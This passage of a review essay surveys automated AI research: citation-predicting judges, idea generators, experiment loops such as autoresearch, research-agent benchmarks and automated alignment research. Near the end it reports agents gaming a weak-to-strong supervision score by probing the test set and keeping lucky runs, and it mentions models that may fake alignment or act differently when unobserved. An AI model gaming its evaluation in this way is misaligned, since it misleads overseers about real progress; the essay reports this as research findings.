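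They paired papers from the same arXiv subcategory that came out at about the same time, drawing on 2.1 million papers posted through 2024. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper had at least eight more citations and the gap was at least 30% of that paper's total. Papers with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but papers with 100 and 75 would not, because the gap is only 25%. This gave 720,341 pairs, of which 83% were in physics and about a tenth in computer science.

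Next they trained the judge. It reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and predicts which has more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

Finally, they trained a generator against the judge. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes eight follow-up ideas. The judge compares each idea with the other seven, and the idea's reward is the share of those comparisons it wins.

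Training clearly improved the judge. The table shows the results for its most accurate version. Random guessing would again score 25%, because the judge had to pick the right paper in both orders.

| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at the ICLR conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
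| Online attention (news, social media, patents) | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The ICLR result is less impressive than it looks, because most of those pairs matched a paper that reviewers rated very highly with one they rated very poorly. The judge was right on 89.7% of pairs in mathematics and 83.5% in computer science, but the mathematics pairs may have been easier, since the untrained model also did best there. If the judge does predict mathematics better, that is mildly encouraging for theory, because a filter selects more ideas from directions it predicts well.

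In computer science, GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% without any of this training, more than the trained judge. Some of the papers may already have been in its training data. Still, strong language models seem to predict citations well, so a pipeline that asks one to rank ideas by "potential impact" may be filtering them by expected citations, even though nobody designed it to.

The evidence for the generator is weaker. Three other language models chose its ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, but they were told to pick the paper that would have more citations, which is the same criterion the generator was trained on. When Tong and colleagues trained the generator with an untrained judge instead, it still won 73.0% of comparisons, so citation training explains only part of the improvement. Nobody carried out any of the ideas.

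Training also doesn't reward the generator for varying its ideas from one paper to the next. Each idea is compared only with the generator's other ideas for the same starting paper, so the generator could propose the same kind of follow-up every time and still be rewarded. Tong and colleagues leave recognising distinctive and diverse ideas to future work.

### Research goals and citation bands

*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) objects that pairs like these often compare papers with different aims, so the judge may pick up on a topic's popularity. Kale and colleagues instead used 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024. A language model summarised each paper as a research goal and an idea, leaving out the results. The researchers then divided each paper's citations by its age and put it in one of five bands, from "very low" (at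 most 0.32 citations a year) to "very high" (at least 40).

Their filter predicted the correct band 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, and was within one band 90.6% of the time. They used it to train a generator, which writes several ideas for one goal and learns from the differences in their predicted bands. A majority of three model judges rated 51.7% of its ideas impactful compared with the original paper's idea, up from 30.7% before training. The judges differed on how many of the trained generator's ideas were impactful, from 19.9% for GPT-5.1 to 81.8% for GPT-4.1. Both ranked it above the untrained version.

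The generator learns from comparisons between ideas for the same goal, so the goal's popularity mostly cancels out during its training. It wouldn't cancel out if a pipeline used the same filter to choose between goals. The filter's training data contain one idea for each paper's goal, so the filter can learn that some goals attract more citations than others, and it would then favor those goals.

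Kale and colleagues say that training made the ideas more concrete and more focused on implementation. In one of their examples, the goal was to investigate the nature of vision transformers, a type of neural network, when they detect fake faces from several kinds of camera. The trained generator produced a proposal for a new architecture with named modules, described as achieving "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built it. One example proves little, but it shows how a model trained on citations might learn to respond to a goal of understanding something by proposing a new method with a benchmark score.

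Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, go further and build citations into their definition of good judgement. They test how well language models estimate the value of papers, and offer the test as a basis for automated systems that rank ideas. The correct answer for each paper is a weighted sum of seven qualities. Citations count for 29.5%, journal prestige for 15.3%, and the three qualities closest to originality for 33.4% together. But Gao and colleagues set the weights by how well each quality predicted citations and journal prestige in 998 quantum physics papers, so originality that nobody cites would get little weight. Another 10.1% depends on the size and international spread of the team, which makes little sense for an idea from a research agent.

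### What matching by field and year corrects

Raw citation counts would favour some fields for reasons unrelated to quality. *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* reports that the median computer science paper from 2009 had 4 citations after five years, while the median environmental science paper had 13. A judge trained on pairs of papers not matched by field would learn to prefer environmental science over computer science.

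Tong and colleagues avoid this by matching papers. Each pair has one winner and one loser from the same subcategory, so number theory and computer vision each produce as many winners as losers. Small fields and recent papers therefore aren't penalised for being small or recent. But a field with few citations contributes fewer pairs, because the winner must have at least eight citations.

Kale and colleagues correct for age but not for subfield. If 10 citations a year is exceptional in a subfield, almost none of its papers can reach the top band, however good they are. Dividing by age can also misjudge papers whose citations arrive unevenly. A paper that got no citations for ten years and then 40 a year for four years would average about 11 a year and land in the middle band, although its current rate belongs in the top one.

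Matching doesn't correct for differences inside a field, and arXiv's subcategories are broad. Its main machine learning category includes training methods, learning theory, interpretability and a good deal of safety research.

Suppose two approaches in the same subcategory each produce 100 papers this year, and every paper next year cites ten of this year's papers on its own approach. If one approach grows to 200 papers next year and the other stays at 100, this year's papers will average 20 citations in the growing approach and 10 in the steady one. A typical pair with one paper from each approach would then meet both of Tong and colleagues' thresholds, and the judge would learn to prefer the growing approach even if the papers were equally good.

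A small approach can do just as well in this example. If it has ten papers a year, each citing all ten from the year before, it also averages 10 citations per paper. The average is higher for approaches that are growing, whose papers have long reference lists, or that people in other areas find useful. Automated pipelines could strengthen the effect of growth, because a filter that sends more experiments to a growing approach also leads to more papers that cite it.

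The judge learned more than topic, though. Tong and colleagues also tested it on pairs of papers with similar topics, and on pairs linked to the same computer science professor. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. So the judge can predict which of two similar papers will do better, and a pipeline that used it only to choose between similar papers would avoid much of the problem.

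### Recognition that comes late

Citations also arrive at different speeds. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tracked about 1.06 million articles published in 2001 for 14 years. They called an article novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and they gave more weight to new combinations when the journals were further apart. Only 11% of articles made any new combination. They called the top 1% in each field "highly novel".

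Highly novel articles were riskier but had a better chance of major success. Their citation counts varied 15% more than those of comparable articles with no new combination, and their odds of being among the most cited 1% were 40% higher. That would raise a 1% chance to about 1.4%, so the great majority still didn't become major successes. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of average citations, was 18% lower than expected.

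In their first three years, highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they became more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to become more likely. Wang and colleagues conclude that measures based on the usual two or three years of citations are biased against novelty.

Some papers go unnoticed for years and then suddenly attract attention. Researchers call them "sleeping beauties". Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, describes a continuous range from mild cases to extreme ones, and reports that the chance of a rarely cited paper gaining recognition falls rapidly the longer it goes unnoticed. A pipeline could therefore lose little by giving up on most uncited papers, but still miss a few very important ones. According to *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*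 (2015), models of how citations accumulate could not predict such late recognition.

The most extreme sleeping beauties usually became important outside the discipline where they first appeared. Wang and colleagues similarly found that novel articles were more likely to be highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own. A citation filter may be better than peer review in this respect, because it can count citations from any field, while reviewers mostly come from the paper's own field.

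Chu and Evans (2021), whose study of 90 million papers is recounted in *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, argue that as research in a field increases, new papers make less of an impression on it and established ideas become harder to challenge. AI research is already a very large field, and pipelines will make it larger. A good new approach may therefore get fewer citations in AI than it would in a smaller field, which would make citations a worse guide to its value.

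Citation filters for AI research have to rely heavily on short citation windows. Tong and colleagues tested their judge on papers from 2025 using citation counts from July 2026, when the papers had been out for roughly 7 to 19 months. At that age, even the highly novel articles in the 2001 data were still behind in citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential late, and they suggest modelling how citations change over time.

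Nobody has measured which AI research directions a short window harms most, but these studies suggest some likely cases:

- a definition of deception that becomes useful only once someone builds a benchmark on it
- an interpretability method that borrows from a distant field such as neuroscience
- a theorem about learning systems that nobody can build yet
- safety research on a behaviour that current models don't show

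Safety research on a well-known failure of a popular model should do much better, because many people are working on the same problem and will cite it right away. A citation filter might therefore shift safety research towards current problems without reducing safety's share of all research.

Waiting longer for citations would help with these cases, but a filter trained only on ten-year citation counts would have to use papers published by 2016, before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. AI researchers also post preprints and read them within days, so recognition may come faster than it did for journal articles in 2001. A window of four or five years might be a reasonable compromise, although it would still miss the moderately novel papers if the older pattern holds.

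### AI tools and the range of topics

The largest study of how AI affects what scientists research is about AI tools, not automated pipelines. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It left out computer science and mathematics to focus on the use of AI in science rather than the development of AI methods.

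To find the papers that used AI, they trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise them from titles and abstracts. Checked against experts' labels, it scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It found 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total. Most of the period studied predates chatbots, and the common methods in these papers include support vector machines and image-recognition networks as well as language models.

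Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. More successful scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, but the advantage in papers and citations remained among scientists with similar early careers. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

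As a group, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a vector, took random batches of papers, and measured how far the most distant paper in each batch was from the batch's average position. In the typical batch, this distance was 4.63% lower for AI papers than for others. The gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The measure is fragile because it depends on a single paper per batch, but the AI papers were also less evenly spread over topics.

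They also measured "engagement", which is how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other. It was 22% lower when the earlier work used AI. Many people were building on the same popular paper without building on one another's results, which makes duplicated work more likely.

Data availability seems to explain much of the narrowing. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data and almost unrelated to a topic's earlier impact or funding priority. They worry that questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are necessarily scarce, will be neglected. This resembles the worry about AI research that has no agreed score, though a question can lack an agreed score even when data are plentiful.

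Papers that used AI received 98.7% more citations a year than papers that didn't. If a citation filter were trained on pairs of papers from the same natural science, the AI paper would therefore often be the more cited one, and the filter could learn to give higher scores to AI methods and the data-rich topics that suit them.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't mean science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for a change across whole disciplines in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, they took random pairs of papers and measured how much their scientific terms differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They then checked whether the trend changed after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

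Topic diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics. It seemed to drop in the health and life sciences, but most of the drop disappeared when 105 standard phrases were removed. These phrases, about licences, ethics approval and data availability, had made papers look more alike. The remaining evidence of a faster decline in the health sciences depends on a single year, 2025.

Diversity in computer science did fall over the decade, by about 0.016 from a level close to 1, but the decline began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to the field's convergence on deep learning and generative AI, which fits the earlier evidence that human researchers were already narrowing their work.

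The two studies are compatible. AI-assisted papers could be narrower than other papers without visibly affecting the average, especially since they are such a small share of the total. Bekkerman and colleagues also had only three years of data after 2022, and most scientists in those years were probably using language models to write and search rather than to choose research questions.

Their measure would also probably miss the neglect of a small direction. Suppose a direction makes up 1% of computer science papers and shares no terms with the rest. If it disappeared completely, the average difference between papers would fall by only about 0.0004, roughly a fifth of the yearly decline before 2023.

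Bekkerman and colleagues found that "interpretability" was not among the 1,000 most common terms in computer science papers in 2015 but ranked 172nd by 2025. Many papers that use the term probably mention it only in passing. But if interpretability research itself is growing quickly, a filter trained on citations should favour it while the growth lasts.

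## What automated experiment loops optimise, from AutoML to research agents

Once an idea has passed the filters, a pipeline usually develops it by hill-climbing on a score, in a loop of training runs. Such a loop can only find improvements that show up in its score by the end of a run, so the choice of score and the run length limit the research it can do.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a small example of an automated experiment loop (Karpathy, 2026). The agent edits only one file, which contains the design of a small language model and the code that trains it. It may not change the file that prepares the data and evaluates the model. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third file.

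Each run trains the model for five minutes on one graphics processor, so the agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode a byte of text it wasn't trained on. Lower is better, because a model that predicts text well needs fewer bits.

Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. He concluded that agents could work on "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient proxy, such as the results of training a smaller network. The claim is broad, but it implies that the loop can't work on goals that lack such a metric or proxy.

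### Three favourable conditions

*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) attributes many recent successes of research agents to bounded problems, short runs and scores that a program can compute. Autoresearch meets all three conditions, with a single editable file, five-minute runs and a score in bits per byte. The conditions tend to be weaker in academic research, where the space of possible ideas is open-ended, people may not recognise an important result for years, and no quick number measures novelty, correctness and long-run value together.

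An agent can make progress with a low success rate if each run is short. About 3% of Karpathy's experiments produced a change worth keeping. At that rate, an agent running one experiment a week would wait about eight months on average for its first success.

The automatic score matters just as much. If a person spent ten minutes judging each of 700 results, the judging alone would take about three working weeks. A developer could use a language model as the judge, but then the loop would optimise for whatever that model rates highly.

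### AutoML and the limits of a search space

Some critics said Karpathy had only rediscovered part of AutoML, automated search over model designs, training settings or learning algorithms. Companies such as Google and Microsoft had used it for years.

Neural architecture search is the branch of AutoML that looks for good network designs. A person first defines a search space, which consists of the allowed parts and the rules for connecting them. A program picks designs from this space, trains them, and measures their accuracy on data they haven't seen. It then makes new designs, often by randomly varying the best ones so far, and repeats the process.

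Suppose a network has eight positions, and each can hold one of seven parts. That gives 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, possible designs. Training each one for five minutes on a single processor would take about 55 years, so the program can try only a small fraction of them.

The person who sets up an automated search makes many of the important decisions before it begins, including which parts a design can use, how to train the candidates and what to measure. A good result may therefore owe more to a well-chosen search space than to the search. Researchers can test this by picking designs at random from the same space and training them in the same way. If these do nearly as well as the designs the search found, the person's choices account for most of the result.

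Karpathy replied to his critics that the older kind of architecture search was "totally useless by comparison". Kahn explains that AutoML systems mostly depend on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while a language model can read research papers and form hypotheses. A language model can also write any code, so it can try designs that nobody listed in advance.

This difference should help unusual methods, but the objective is as fixed as before. An agent running autoresearch could invent a new kind of network, but it couldn't discover that bits per byte is the wrong thing to measure. It would also have no reason to find out why one of its 20 changes worked, because an explanation doesn't lower the score.

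### What the agent benchmarks include

Benchmarks for research agents show which kinds of research people have managed to turn into automated experiment loops. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is based on a public contest to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3.

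Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks gives an agent the code behind one record and asks it to match the next. The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record was 10 minutes, the next was 8 and the agent manages 9, it scores 0.5. The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested struggled even when given a description of the change that had produced the new record. That result is out of date. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work and lists a 2026 version of the contest in which agents beat the human baseline.

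Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built *ResearchGym* to test agents on tasks closer to real research. They took five prominent conference papers from 2025 and removed the new method from each paper's code, leaving the data, the evaluation and the older methods used for comparison. The agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones, and one based on GPT-5 did so in 1 of 15 runs. Current models would probably do much better, but how the researchers selected the five papers is still informative.

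The selection started with 1,387 papers. Automatic filters removed surveys, analyses and theory, papers without public code or data, and papers whose experiments needed more than 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. People then chose 5 of the remaining 90 papers that had objective grading, room for creative methods and experiments that could finish in a reasonable time.

Each of these rules makes sense for a benchmark, but together they exclude most of the work that people fear automation will neglect. If developers use such benchmarks to train or choose agents, agents will improve fastest at research that passes these filters. The filters weren't meant to measure what a pipeline would choose to study, so they aren't evidence of agents' preferences.

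The GPT-5 agent succeeded on one of the five tasks, which was about explaining a model's predictions on data that change over time. It beat the method in the original paper. The benchmark could include work on explanations because researchers had already developed scores for that kind of explanation.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) contains 18 tasks from ten areas of machine learning. Five of the areas concern whether people can trust a system: generalisation, robustness, privacy, fairness and unlearning (making a model forget some of its training data). Each task gives the agent an existing method to improve and a metric for measuring the improvement. The agent gets 100 steps per task, and each validation run must finish within 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

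An agent can hill-climb on any research direction, including fairness and privacy, once somebody has given it a metric, a baseline and a quick test. This should help the parts of safety research that people can measure, and it suggests that "safety" is too broad a category for predicting neglect.

### Which agents do well, and why diversity doesn't help

Zou and colleagues compared six agents that all ran on GPT-5.4. They measured improvement as a fraction of the range between the worst and best possible scores, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 79% counts as 0.19. The template-free version of The AI Scientist averaged 0.193, and autoresearch, a much simpler hill-climber, averaged 0.192. The other four did clearly worse.

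Autoresearch did best on tasks where many small changes helped, and got stuck on tasks where most changes failed. Zou and colleagues built a seventh agent, which beat the other six. It starts as a simple hill-climber and searches more broadly when it stops making progress.

They also found that agents that improved early and kept exploring in a few consistent directions tended to do better. The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried had no significant association with its final score. These are only correlations, and they apply within a task that someone else had chosen. Even so, a developer who tunes an agent on such tasks has little reason to make it explore more widely, though wider exploration might matter a lot when the agent chooses its own questions.

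### Adding a second objective

A developer can add another score to cover something the first one leaves out. Suppose an automated search is tuning a model that recommends whether to approve loans. If the search optimises only accuracy, it will ignore any difference in how the model treats two groups of applicants. The developer could require the two groups' approval rates to be within five percentage points of each other, and the search would then reject any model with a larger gap.

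This would help, but it would still leave a lot unmeasured. If the model approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the search can satisfy the rule equally well by approving more people in the second group or by rejecting more people in the first. Satisfying the rule also doesn't show whether equal approval rates are the right standard of fairness, or whether the records used to measure accuracy reflect past discrimination.

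Adding objectives also raises the question of how to trade them off. With two scores there is often no single best model, because one may be slightly more accurate and another slightly fairer. Somebody has to choose between them or set a limit, as in the loan example. The search can help by showing how much accuracy each option would lose, but the choice itself is still not scored.

A metric therefore lets an automated loop work on the measurable part of a research direction. It may also draw attention away from the rest, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. If a company can report a fairness score that improves every week, a slow study of whether the score measures fairness may seem less urgent.

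### Two open-ended research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents handle a research question without a metric. They took questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data differ from the data it was built for.

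For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit and separate GPU credit to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. It had full control of a computer and internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper, on the grounds that they had spent months on the same question and the agent could not have looked up their answer.

Both papers were clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the tables paper got a 1. The agents handled all of the engineering, including hundreds of hours of GPU computing, and did impressive literature reviews. They also started from hypotheses much like the human authors' own.

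Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours, after testing them on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some positive results from one method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach later, and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

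Small experiments are especially likely to make an agent reject ambitious ideas when it tests those first. Suppose an agent starts with three true, ambitious hypotheses, and its quick test can detect each effect only 30% of the time. About a third of the time, it will wrongly reject all three and then settle for something more modest. Kirgis and colleagues saw this pattern, with agents starting with their most novel hypothesis and ending up with their weakest.

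The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, but the feedback didn't fix the projects. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An agent on a scored task can see that a change hasn't worked, but a critical review doesn't show it whether to fix the paper or start again.

Knowing when to stop is also hard without a score. Abdelmoneum and colleagues found that early versions of their system often kept revising a paper long after the main results were in place, and sometimes made it worse. They now use fixed checkpoints and ask a person what to do next when further work seems unlikely to add much.

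Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The human authors might also have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so it is less likely that one model or piece of software was to blame. Stronger models have come out since. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the position they are known for in the debate about self-improving AI could have influenced the study.

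The case studies show that these agents were bad at open-ended research, but not that a pipeline would neglect it. A company might respond by giving open-ended questions to people. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If open-ended work takes half of a project's time, making the other half a hundred times faster makes the project slightly less than twice as fast. The open-ended work then takes almost all of the remaining time, which gives the company a strong reason to put its best people on it.

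That reason applies only to open-ended work that the company needs for its own goals. The company will investigate a puzzling result that delays the next model, but a question about whether the model would behave differently when nobody is watching may not delay anything. That question won't become a bottleneck unless somebody decides that the model can't be released without an answer.

### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

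Progress on scored work has sped up. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at how much AI speeds up a leading company's research.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

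Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training isn't the explanation.

METR had good measurements for well-specified tasks but not for other tasks, so its finding doesn't show that progress on those other tasks has stayed the same. It considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, similarly notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis of public benchmarks, has the same limitation and warns that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have seen the same speed-up.

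Together, METR's figures and the case studies suggest that agents can greatly speed up work that has a score while making little progress on a question that has none. But one source measures a company's benchmark results and the other measures two attempts at writing a paper, so we can't use them to estimate the size of that difference.

They also don't show how Anthropic divides its effort. METR had planned to check how the company splits its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have been direct evidence about relative neglect. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders therefore have only Anthropic's own figure of about 6% for safety during one week in July.

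### Slow, costly and unrepeatable experiments

The time limits in this work are short by the standards of a research career:

| | Time allowed | How the result is judged |
|---|---|---|
| autoresearch | 5 minutes per run | Bits per byte of unseen text |
| FML-bench | 40 minutes per validation run, 100 steps | Each task's own metric |
| ResearchGym | Up to 24 hours for a project | The original paper's metrics |
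| Kirgis and colleagues | Six days for a project | Review by the original authors |

A loop has a reason to favour short experiments, because it can run more of them. In 48 hours, one processor can run 576 five-minute experiments, 72 forty-minute experiments or two day-long ones. If 3% of experiments succeed whatever their length, the five-minute experiments would produce about 17 successes and the forty-minute ones about 2, while the day-long ones would have a 6% chance of producing one. To justify the time, a success from a day-long experiment would have to be worth 288 times as much as one from a five-minute experiment.

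Sometimes it is worth that much, and a developer who knew this could adjust for it. A harder problem is that a short run can be misleading. Suppose a change makes a model learn more slowly at first but end up better. After five minutes the model looks worse, so the loop discards the change. Karpathy says autoresearch finds the best model for a given machine "in that time budget", which may not be the best for a longer run.

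We partly know how often this happens. Even with five-minute pilots, the filter that Foster and colleagues tested picked the worse of two programs about one time in five. But Karpathy's 20 changes still helped when he combined them in a larger model, and the GPT-2 speed contest produced Muon, a method for adjusting a network during training that later proved useful for much larger models. Quick experiments on small models are clearly a decent guide to some of what matters in large ones.

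Short experiments on small models are a much worse guide to things that small models don't do. If a behaviour appears only in the largest models, or only after months of use by real people, no five-minute experiment will reveal it. Some of these questions also allow only one attempt, because a company may train its largest model only once, and nobody can exactly recreate the conditions of an incident with a deployed system. A loop that works by comparing a changed version with an unchanged one can't make that comparison in these cases.

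Automation could increase the pressure to keep experiments short. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling Anthropic's overall rate of progress would take roughly ten times as much research labour. The estimate, which Cotra calls very uncertain, comes from a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. If labour grew tenfold while computing power for experiments only doubled, each unit of labour would have a fifth as much computing power.

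A company in that position could run many more small experiments, or it could use the extra labour to choose experiments more carefully and run the best few for a long time. Both would be reasonable, and the public evidence doesn't show which one companies are doing. The benchmarks' designers left out slow and costly experiments, mostly so that other people could afford to use the benchmarks. Their results therefore don't show how much slow research a pipeline would drop if it had a large budget and no restrictions on which experiments it could run.

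### Replication and negative results

A hill-climbing loop gives no credit for repeating an experiment, because confirming an old result doesn't improve the score. Yet repeats can help even when the score is the only goal, because they catch changes that only appeared to improve it. If random variation made 1% of useless changes look like improvements, the agent would keep about seven useless changes in 700 experiments. Rerunning all 20 of the changes it kept would add less than 3% to the number of runs and would expose nearly all of the seven.

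Some systems include a check of this kind. Zou and colleagues let agents see only validation scores during the search, then tested the best version of the code on separate data. This protects against a final result that looked good only by luck, but doesn't show which individual changes were useful.

Replication can also enter the loop once someone sets up a way to score it. The speedrunning benchmark rewards agents for reproducing known improvements, and Kirgis and colleagues list CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published studies from their code and data. But these scores reward agreement with a result that people already believe. An agent that correctly discovered that a published result was false would look like one that had failed to reproduce it.

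It is unclear whether automated research would neglect negative results. In autoresearch, the agent discards the code for a failed change but keeps a log of the experiment, so a person could later learn from the 680 changes that didn't help. Each entry shows only that a change failed to help a small model within five minutes, but human researchers often don't record even that much.

Agents that write papers don't seem to avoid negative results either. The AI Scientist's best-reviewed workshop paper reported one. The agents in the case studies began with more marketable claims and gave them up when their experiments failed, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. If anything, the agents were too willing to conclude that something didn't work. The agent studying tables tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded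 that no useful signals existed, which the human reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

A convincing negative result often needs a larger experiment than a positive one, because it has to rule out small effects. As a rule of thumb, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as much data. The negative results that short experiments readily produce are therefore rarely convincing.

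## Safety research with and without a benchmark

Agents can already optimise some safety research in a fast experiment loop, but nobody knows how to score some of the rest. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In *number-go-up* research, they check whether an agreed number has improved, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. In *normal science*, they ask whether an experiment was informative and whether an explanation fits the data. For example, researchers found that training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in other ways, and further experiments can test explanations of why. In *conceptual research*, people can judge the work only by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment or proof can settle the question in time.

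Alignment research includes all three kinds. The conceptual kind includes identifying new threats, clarifying what it means for a system to have goals, and combining evidence into an overall case that a system is safe. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual research, where experts often keep disagreeing. But a conceptual question can become partly testable. For example, researchers can now run some tests on real models of whether an AI system might only pretend to share its developers' goals.

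*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work by its purpose. Empirical research runs experiments, conceptual research works out what to aim for and how to measure it, and direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by checking its training data. Experimenters currently design most of their own benchmarks and metrics, and often find this the hardest part. Cotton-Barratt nevertheless counts this design work as conceptual research, because agents could plausibly automate the rest of empirical research without it. Alignment experiments take much the same skills as capabilities experiments, so agents should become able to run both at about the same time, which would make it more urgent to decide which metrics they should pursue.

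### Nine agents on one scored problem

In April 2026, Anthropic tested how well agents, which it calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), handle a scored alignment problem. The problem, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

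The score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

(accuracy with the new method − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

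The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 probably overstates the agents' advantage. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting methods that happened to do well on the test data. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. However, the best method also worked when the researchers applied it to mathematics and coding data, so its success wasn't specific to the original test. A second method worked in mathematics but failed in coding.

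Wen and colleagues then tried another of the agents' strong methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly, and one failed attempt is weak evidence about the other methods. Still, agents can get a very good score on small models without producing anything useful for large ones.

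Wen and colleagues also argue that automation could help unscored work, because researchers now spend time on well-specified problems that they could spend on vaguer and riskier ideas that need human judgement. If agents take over the well-specified problems, people can move to the rest. This seems right, but it depends on how people use the time they gain. They might spend it supervising agents and repairing the tests that agents have learned to cheat.

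### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems that already had public benchmarks. These included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with a harmful request). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train a small model to behave better. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

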